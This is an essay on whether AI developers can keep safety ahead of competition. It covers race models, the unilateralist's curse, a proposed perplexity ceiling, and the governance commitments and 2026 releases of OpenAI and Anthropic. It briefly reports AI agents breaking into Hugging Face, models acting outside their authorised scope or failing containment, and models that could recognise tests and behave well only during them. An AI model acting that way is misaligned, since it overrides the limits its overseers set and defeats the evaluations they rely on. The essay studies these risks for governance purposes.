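The lowest possible score is also unknown, though it must be above zero because some text is unpredictable. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.3. Near the minimum, small improvements in the score may bring large gains in ability, so equal steps in the ceiling would not be equally cautious.

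Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured the scores, and OpenAI admits that the amount of test text is small. Mowshowitz thinks Ord is probably wrong. He considers perplexity useful even if the scores can only be compared within one company, because they would still show how quickly that company is progressing.

Pachocki is right about that, but perplexity measures capability. A model with a low score could be honest or deceptive, and well guarded or free for anyone to download. The proposal addresses safety only through the milestone required to go past the ceiling, and that milestone has no number. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that nobody has said how to measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki chose a measure of capability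 because he had one, whereas developers have no agreed measure of safety.

The ceiling also wouldn't do much to rank research directly. Research on interpretability and medical AI needn't change a model's perplexity, so both would get the same score. But the ceiling could matter a great deal indirectly, because once a developer reaches it, research on monitoring is the only way to get permission for a larger model. The managers who most want that model would then have a reason to give the monitoring team whatever it needs.

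### Would a rough sorting be enough?

To rank programmes precisely, a developer would need to know how far each one brings forward both dangers and safeguards, and how much of that would happen anyway. The errors in its estimates would also have to be smaller than the differences between programmes, which were at most 1.5 points in the example with invented numbers.

A simpler method is to sort programmes into three groups: clearly protective, clearly dangerous and unclear. People can often do this by looking at how the work operates, without estimating any probabilities. Preventing thieves from copying a dangerous model is protective. Giving everyone a model that finds flaws in hospital software, before anyone has repaired them, is dangerous. Medical AI, training from human feedback and much interpretability research are unclear.

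Projects in the protective group get computing power first, until more would no longer help much. Those in the dangerous group wait until somebody has built the missing safeguard. Other goals, such as health and revenue, can decide among the unclear projects, subject to any limit on risk. Sorting projects this way also avoids the circular preferences that arose when a developer treated small differences in safety as ties, because it classifies each project separately instead of comparing projects in pairs. However, two nearly identical projects may fall into different groups.

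OpenAI sorted its projects in roughly this way in August 2026, when it moved safety research to its secure systems before other projects. It only needed to know which projects to move first, not how much safer each one would make the world.

The groups are less helpful for dividing a budget, because a manager can't use them to decide whether to hire ten more people for interpretability or for security, or how much to spend on the two together. Weinberg suggested paying for basic science as a fixed share of the spending on the applied fields that might use it. A developer could similarly tie its spending on protective research to the size of its training runs, so that the safety budget grows with the models. Somebody would still have to choose the share, but wouldn't have to make hundreds of separate budget decisions.

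If protective projects get computing power first, teams will also be tempted to call their projects protective when they aren't. Ren and colleagues' test helps check such claims, because a team that says it makes models safer should be able to show an improvement that a larger model wouldn't have brought anyway. People outside the team should judge the evidence, for the reason Weinberg gave, and should sort the projects again whenever models change enough to make the earlier results doubtful.

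The group of projects whose effect on safety is unclear will probably be large and may include the most expensive ones. A larger training run might start in this group and become clearly dangerous as the model's abilities outgrow the available monitoring. A ceiling like Pachocki's would set the point at which that happens, and developers can agree on that point without first agreeing on the value of anything below it.

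## Does a shared goal hold among independent developers?

A ceiling on capability protects people only if every developer stays under it. Developers that sincerely put safety first might still exceed it, for different reasons. They may also want something besides safety, such as beating their competitors. They may share the goal but disagree about whether a particular step is dangerous. Or each may think the world is safest if it builds the more capable system first. The reason matters because a deal to share profits might reduce rivalry but would not prevent an honest mistake.

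### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of rivalry between AI developers is older than most of the companies it now describes. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Three quantities describe each team:

- c, its capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ;
- s, its precautions, which it chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete);
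- e, its enmity towards the other teams, from 0 to 1.

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions (c − s) finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. A team with e = 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

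The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with shortcuts. When µ is small, the teams are nearly equal in ability, and the one that takes the most risk usually wins.

Suppose no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. If one team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

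s = µ/(en),

or at full precautions if that comes to more than 1. No team can then do better by changing its own precautions alone, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium. With µ = 2, five teams and an enmity of 1, each team sets s at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its level of precaution, s, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up could overtake it by cutting its own precautions to just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the most caution the leader can take without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. A leader with a small lead over a bitter rival therefore takes almost no precautions.

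In the intermediate case, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. The next table shows the chance of disaster in all three cases when µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

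In this model, more teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely, with one exception. Adding teams can lower the risk if skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Only the weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When the importance of skill (µ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

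Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another, because a team that can't see a rival close behind has no special reason to neglect safety. Today's developers are near the other extreme, since they publish benchmark scores and can all try one another's products. OpenAI moved the industry slightly further that way by publishing its perplexity scores. The table leaves out a drawback of secrecy, which is that developers can hardly agree to slow down together if they can't see what the others are doing.

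The teams also do badly by their own standards. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms and gives a formula for each firm's expected payoff. By this formula, five bitter rivals who know nothing of each other's capabilities can each expect 0.08 in the race above, compared with 0.20 if all of them took full precautions.

Every team in the model ranks a disaster as the worst outcome and could honestly sign a statement that avoiding one is vital. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that real teams, too, may fully understand the danger and still move resources away from safety to beat a competitor. Agreeing that a catastrophe would be terrible doesn't make teams indifferent about who wins.

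The model is crude because it has a single race with a single winner. Real developers release one AI system after another, and the company in second place can earn billions, so they should be less desperate to win than the teams in the table.

### When safety gets cheaper

Better safety technology can make a race more dangerous. Suppose engineers discover a technique that halves the danger of every shortcut, so that a team with precautions s causes a disaster with probability (1 − s)/2. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this case, but their equations make it easy to work out.

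The two bitter rivals in the second row of the table know nothing about anyone's capability. Before the discovery, they took full precautions and the risk was zero. Neither had a reason to cut its precautions by a small amount ε, because it would have gained ε/2 and lost ε/2. After the discovery, a team that makes the same cut still gains ε/2 but loses only ε/4. Both teams therefore keep cutting until they have no precautions left, and the chance of disaster rises to 50 per cent.

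This example is deliberately harsh, because the two teams were exactly at the point where they would switch between taking precautions and taking shortcuts. With five teams, the discovery lowers the risk from 60 per cent to only 50 per cent. The risk would have fallen to 30 per cent if the teams had kept their old precautions.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from not at all to full speed. Safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe, and the risk depends on how far the leading firm exceeds that level. The firms are more willing to hold back when safety research is faster, the danger is greater, or they are more patient. Faster safety research presumably helps because a firm can stay within the safe level without giving up much speed, whereas the invented technique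 above reduced the downside of taking shortcuts.

Even so, racing never quite goes away. If the danger is low, firms that start out equal on safety can't sustain permanent restraint. In a middle range of danger, two outcomes are stable. Either both firms race or both hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Racing remains a possible outcome even if safety research moves almost as fast as the maximum speed of development.

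People seem to behave roughly as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They responded to the opponent's last move and to their own position, and those behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Their general appetite for risk alone didn't explain the pattern. A game with volunteers is weak evidence about a company with a board and lawyers, but a company that falls behind also risks losing employees and investors.

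### Ten careful developers and one mistake

Even if the rivalry disappeared and every developer cared only about the common good, they could misjudge which steps are safe.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. Each member estimates whether the step would do more good than harm and takes it if the answer is yes. Since one member is enough, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate in the group, even if the typical estimate is quite accurate. The group therefore takes such steps more often than it should, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

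Schubert (2022) lists some cases where this could happen, including a leak of information about weapons technology and a single country's decision to cool the planet by geoengineering. His historical example is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

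Suppose a training run is too dangerous, and each of ten developers has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore about 40 per cent, even though every developer is careful and well meaning. If they face five such decisions, the chance of at least one mistake is 92 per cent.

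Agreeing on the goal doesn't change these numbers. Adopting a stricter form of the goal doesn't help either, since a developer that gives safety lexical priority still has to estimate which option is safer.

Letting any developer veto the step would replace this error with the opposite one. Suppose the training run is a good idea, perhaps because its model would help to defend hospitals, and each developer has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. With ten vetoes, the chance that somebody blocks it is again 40 per cent. A majority vote makes both errors much less likely.

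| Who decides | Chance that a bad step goes ahead | Chance that a good step doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can go ahead | 40% | Almost zero |
| Any one developer can block it | Almost zero | 40% |
| More than half must approve | About 3 in a million | About 6 in 100,000 |

The last row is too optimistic because it assumes that errors are independent. Developers read the same research and use many of the same tests. If a new model can recognise those tests and behave well during them, it may fool all ten developers at once. If either all developers made the same mistake or none did, the chance of error would be 5 per cent under any voting rule, and both the curse and the benefit of voting would disappear. Real developers' errors are somewhere between independent and perfectly correlated.

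Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. In practice, according to Schubert, a group can set up a procedure for deciding together, talk before anyone acts, or adopt a norm that members defer to what the others believe or do.

A developer can also correct for the curse on its own by demanding stronger evidence than it would need if nobody else could act. Each of the ten would have to cut its own chance of a mistake to about half a per cent to bring the combined chance back down to 5 per cent. A developer about to take a step that several competitors have considered and declined should treat their decisions as evidence, though it will often be hard to tell whether they thought the step too dangerous or too expensive.

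*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without society's consent has often turned out well, and notes that Bostrom and his colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support conformity. This is a good argument for letting people publish unpopular ideas or start odd companies, but history is a poor guide to steps that might kill everyone, because there can be no historical record of one that did.

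The number of developers matters as much as their quality. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for all, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence. Several belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the 72 could not have paid for a dangerous training run. But if the cost of a given step falls far enough for all of them to take it, and each has only a 1 per cent chance of taking it wrongly, there is a 51 per cent chance that at least one will.

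### Leading for the sake of safety

A developer can also race because it puts safety first. If somebody is going to build very powerful AI anyway, a company that thinks it is the most careful may conclude that it should be in the lead.

Anthropic makes the most developed version of this argument. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He wants a middle way, which he calls a "race to the top", where companies compete on safety.

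Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic can make everyone's models safer than they would be if it didn't exist. He reasons that the danger from AI depends on how people train, test and guard their models, and that a careful company can invent safety methods and publish them for others to adopt. Its practices also attract good staff. When a recruit accepts an offer because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon become more interested in it.

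He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he concedes that a company does more to raise its rivals' standards when it is in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

Invented numbers can illustrate this concession. Suppose the existing developers carry a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a more careful company would carry 10 per cent. If it joins them and has an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls to 20 per cent. Now suppose its arrival makes everyone hurry, which adds 10 points to each company's risk. The overall risk returns to 30 per cent, so the careful company's entry has not reduced it. If its good example then takes 10 points off the others' risk, the overall risk falls to 25 per cent. Whether Anthropic makes the world safer therefore depends on whether it improves its rivals' habits more than it hurries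 them. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei's story about recruits, though not from a neutral source, is some evidence that Anthropic improves its rivals' habits.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to the top and one to superintelligence, and draws others into both. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's standards are still far too low. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company in second place can lead by example, though less powerfully. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out in time.

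*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds an argument about time, using a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Safety research raises the level of capability that a developer can handle safely, while other research raises the level it has actually reached. Development is safe as long as the actual level stays below the safe limit, so a developer has to hold back if it sees that its capability is about to exceed that limit. Racing makes holding back harder and gives safety researchers less time to study each generation of models.

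Amodei responds that a month of research teaches more with some models than with others. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous AI, and he compares studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He calls current models a gold mine. If he is right, developers lost little by going fast until recently but would lose a lot by going fast now, which he accepts. He and his critics then disagree mostly about the past and about how much developers need to slow down.

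A deeper problem is that any developer can use the argument that the most careful company should lead. Every company can believe it is the most careful, even though only one can be. These beliefs can be mistaken, and the company that most overrates its own care will have the strongest reason to push ahead. A shared goal can therefore give each developer a reason to race the others.

### What the developers' employees signed

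In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and said that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for setting the pace together.

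The signatories included senior staff. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and four of his co-founders; Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen of OpenAI; the chief scientist of Meta's AI division; and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The companies' own responses were mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

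Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, rightly insists that the letter asks for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. That made it easy to sign. One Google signatory thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than a panic. Shantanu Jain, an OpenAI employee quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, gave a blunter reason for the letter. He wrote that, by default, it is in each company's interest to accelerate as hard as it can, even if humanity would be better off going slower.

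That statement summarizes the race model, and it comes from somebody inside the race. It isn't conclusive, since people who want to keep going can also use competitive pressure as an excuse. But John Schulman, the chief scientist of another developer, Thinking Machines, said he signed the letter because it helps create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, which it could do even if it changed nobody's mind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a middle range in which firms race or hold back depending on what they expect of each other, and there such common knowledge could determine which they do.

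### Agreement in September, releases in the autumn

On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter and called for slower progress now. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that, within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in without waiting for anyone else to act.

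Dario Amodei's main competitors agreed with him surprisingly quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI accepted the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

These endorsements were weaker than they looked. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk accepted the whole plan, and that Musk named no policy. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping a model in-house does little to address Amodei's first worry, because a developer can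 use an unreleased model to build the next one.

The developers kept releasing models all autumn. The critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* lists Anthropic's releases, the first of which came ten days after the essay. Google released models even faster. Its Gemini 4 Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks and replaced one barely seven weeks old, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

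| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Anthropic | Released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI | Suspended work on its most capable models after a containment failure |
| 1 October | Google | Introduced Gemini 4 Argon |
| Late October | Google | Unveiled Gemini 4 Carbon, its new flagship |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| November | OpenAI | Released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers |
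| 18 November | Google | Released Gemini 4 Neon, with a cyber version for vetted customers to follow |
| By 19 November | OpenAI | Brought out GPT-6.2 Sol |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model's training |

None of the developers broke a promise by releasing these models. Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and some of the models were only modest advances. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) advertised Google's model mainly as a cheaper way to do complex coding and analysis, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found only a small improvement over Carbon. A cheaper model with nearly the same capabilities need not add much danger.

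By the end of November, Amodei's law to set the pace for everyone and Pachocki's industry-wide ceiling were still only proposals, and President Trump had rejected a slowdown. The leaders of four developers had agreed that the industry should go slower, but no two of them had agreed on how much.

### Which explanation fits?

Rivalry between the developers fits this record best. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported pacing, and hundreds of their staff said that competition stopped any one company from doing it. If the developers had simply disagreed about the danger, we would expect some of them to deny it.

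The delays are also consistent with a race, because in the model where everyone knows everyone's capability, a leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A company would say this if it were using part of its lead for safety and knew how much remained. Anthropic says it would wait longer if necessary, but nobody will know whether it would do so with a competitor about to overtake it until that happens.

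Google's frequent releases don't show that it took more risks because it was behind, as players did in the experiment. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were pulling away from everyone else in September, which would have given Google reason to hurry. But Neon ranked third on a leading index of model performance in November, and Google reports that Neon took actions outside its assigned task in only 0.09 per cent of cases.

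Honest mistakes explain little of what happened in 2026, but that figure shows why they remain a danger. The figure comes from Google alone, and outsiders had not verified it when Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026) reported it. Each developer was still mostly deciding for itself whether its next model was safe, which is the situation the unilateralist's curse describes. In a clear case of the curse, one developer would take a step that several others had already examined and refused, and none of that autumn's releases obviously fit that description.

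The belief that the most careful developer should lead is the hardest explanation to test, because it produces almost the same behaviour as rivalry. A company that wants to win for money and one that wants to win for safety will both buy more chips and release strong models. Anthropic has given safety as its reason for being at the frontier, and Amodei still rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

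The two motives should lead to different choices when a company can safely give up its lead. A developer that leads only for safety's sake should welcome a binding limit on every developer, including itself, even if the limit lets others catch up. Amodei's support for such a law is some evidence of this motive. But a company near the front can also benefit from rules that stop its rivals from advancing, so support for a limit that set Anthropic back more than its rivals would be stronger evidence.

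## Can a developer bind itself to put safety first?

A developer that wants to put safety first can give up some of its own freedom before safety requires an actual sacrifice, without waiting for a law that applies to everyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence have all tried this.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster took the standard example of self-binding from Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to untie him. This worked because only the crew could release him. A company that promises to put safety first can usually release itself. It will tend to keep the promise only as long as it would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it, and either loss can change later.

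### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI offered to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI and help it instead. No other developer has offered to sacrifice as much. Amodei, who then led research at OpenAI, wrote most of the charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

In that one situation, the charter gives a good outcome for humanity lexical priority over OpenAI's own success. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values, cares enough about safety and is close enough to AGI. The promise also takes effect when it is most tempting to break, because a company two years from AGI has the most to gain from getting there first.

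OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, since Dario Amodei, who runs it, wrote most of the charter, and in October 2026 Mowshowitz thought the company clearly had the best models on the market. The two companies may have come closest to joining forces in November 2023, when Amodei turned down a proposal to merge them, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). They have competed ever since. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is breaking its promise or honestly thinks that nobody has met the conditions, so the promise does little to restrain it.

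### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to safety research. If it had secured 100 units and went on to use 1,000 over the next four years, the pledge would come to 20 units, or 2 per cent of the total. A developer that wants its safety research to keep up with its models has to promise a share of future computing power.

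Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team hadn't received even the smaller amount, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI broke up the team ten months after announcing it. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike went to Anthropic, where he now leads alignment research.

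OpenAI never published figures for the team's computing power, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only when people who knew about it talked to reporters. Nobody outside the company had any right to demand that OpenAI provide the promised computing power. The pledge's one advantage over the charter was that it set a number, which critics could accuse OpenAI of missing.

### When OpenAI's board used its power

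OpenAI had also tried to bind itself through its structure. A nonprofit board controlled the business, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him.

Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive five days after the board dismissed him. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, wanted him back, and so did most of the staff, many of whom held valuable equity. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

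The directors never gave safety as their reason, so this didn't directly test whether a board can put safety above profit. But it showed that a board may be unable to use its full legal authority over a company. The directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't run an AI company without its engineers, who were ready to leave for Microsoft. Any board that stopped a profitable model would also need its engineers to stay.

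Staff may be more willing to accept a financial loss for the sake of safety than one caused by an unexplained dismissal. In September 2026 Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival (Hindustan Times, *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*). It is hard to know how many of his colleagues would do the same until they face that choice.

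### What OpenAI's directors may consider

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must pursue a stated public benefit as well as profit, in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change in return for a set of conditions.

Under one condition in the Delaware attorney general's statement of no objection, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes these directors. Its safety and security committee can halt a model's release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

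This rule gives lexical priority to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not to safety. It stops a director from taking risks for revenue, but she can still weigh the good a model would do against the danger. In the example of the three programmes, she could not count the revenue from C, the larger model, but would still put C first if she ranked the programmes by expected value.

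A director can still consider the excluded reason indirectly. She can argue that OpenAI needs money to fulfil its mission, and that a delay would let a company that cares less about humanity take the lead. The rule seems to allow this, because she would be considering revenue for the sake of the mission. Somebody also has to decide which questions count as safety and security issues.

Still, this agreement is the strongest commitment OpenAI has made, because officials outside the company are party to it. The company must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. The main weakness is that nearly the same people sat on the Foundation's board and the company's board when the agreement was made. It gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board.

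### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it could have sold and had planned to release in October. It did so after its own researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

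No regulator forced OpenAI to do this, and Anthropic had released a strong new model six days earlier. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes accept a commercial loss when their researchers object.

It is weaker evidence that safety outranks revenue, because the same decision mostly served both goals. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that does things they haven't authorised, especially two months after OpenAI's agents broke into another company. OpenAI also had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on the market by 19 November, so the loss was fairly small. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that behaved well for them, but that could help someone make a weapon.

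### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's seven founders, all former OpenAI employees, designed a different structure. They planned from early on to hand control of the board to outside experts who would gain little from the company's success, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described in 2023. These experts are the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

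The trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, so it would have to choose directors willing to do it. Anthropic intends to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security.

The November 2026 stock market listing also gave the founders a strong position. Together they hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares the company issues. The share lasts until about three years after the number of remaining founders falls below three. The trust still chooses most of the board, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks more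 like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders would win if their staff backed them, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI in 2023. It may be sensible to write this into the rules, since a trust that fought both the founders and the staff would probably lose anyway. But then the trust can't restrain the founders when restraint matters most, which is when they and their employees all want to go ahead.

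The founders have reduced their own financial stake in that decision. They have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, and employees' special voting shares depend mostly on how much equity they have pledged. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Amodei, including some options. At the closing price on 30 November, these would be worth roughly $26 billion, and the fifth left after his pledge would still be worth about $5 billion.

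Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors have a looser duty than OpenAI's. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated public benefit, with no rule for how much each counts. Although Anthropic calls itself "safety-first", its directors' formal duty therefore lets them consider profit when they decide about safety, which OpenAI's directors may not do.

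Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue the directors for failing to balance these interests only if they own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Nobody else can sue to enforce the public benefit, including people whom a catastrophe would kill.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, and not to resume until the safeguards caught up. The promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the frontier safety framework it first published in September 2023.

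The policy did affect some decisions. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were about to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He delayed the release for further tests and called the decision painful. After nearly a week the testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, as Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) reports from a Bloomberg article.

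Anthropic also failed to keep other commitments in the policy when they came due. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the warning signs testers should look for, before any model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having published those warning signs. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The current version did set out in general terms which capabilities would require the fourth level. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up document that few people would have opened.

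In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer stop development because safeguards were inadequate if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic had a serious argument for this. If the most careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones may build the most dangerous systems. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, had also wanted developers to revise their early commitments. He suggested judging developers by how often they make these revisions and whether they eventually answer the open questions.

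But a developer can revise a policy because it has learned something about the danger or because the policy has become harder to keep. Anthropic wrote its original pledge for the case in which safeguards fall behind capabilities, and what it had learned since was mainly about its competitors. The new condition also permits the company to act like the leader in the previous section's race model, which takes precautions only in proportion to its lead. The pledge to pause was meant to prevent that behaviour.

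### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion. In its prospectus, the company warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests over the short, medium or long term. For example, it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities. It doesn't guarantee that it will fulfil its mission either: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

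Warnings like these reduce a company's legal risk when it acts safely. An investor who read that Anthropic might hold back a model will find it hard to claim later that the company misled her. But permission to sacrifice profit doesn't oblige a company to do so. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also says in the prospectus that it won't slow down alone and that it will lose to its rivals if it can't get AI systems to improve AI systems.

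Altman made the opposite decision about going public, at least in public statements. On 12 September he said that OpenAI would not list in 2026 because, with everything happening in safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment". Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* treats this partly as a dig at a rival, since OpenAI had already let people know that it probably wouldn't be ready before 2027. If it wouldn't have been ready anyway, Altman gave up very little by ruling out 2026.

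### Six weeks and fourteen days

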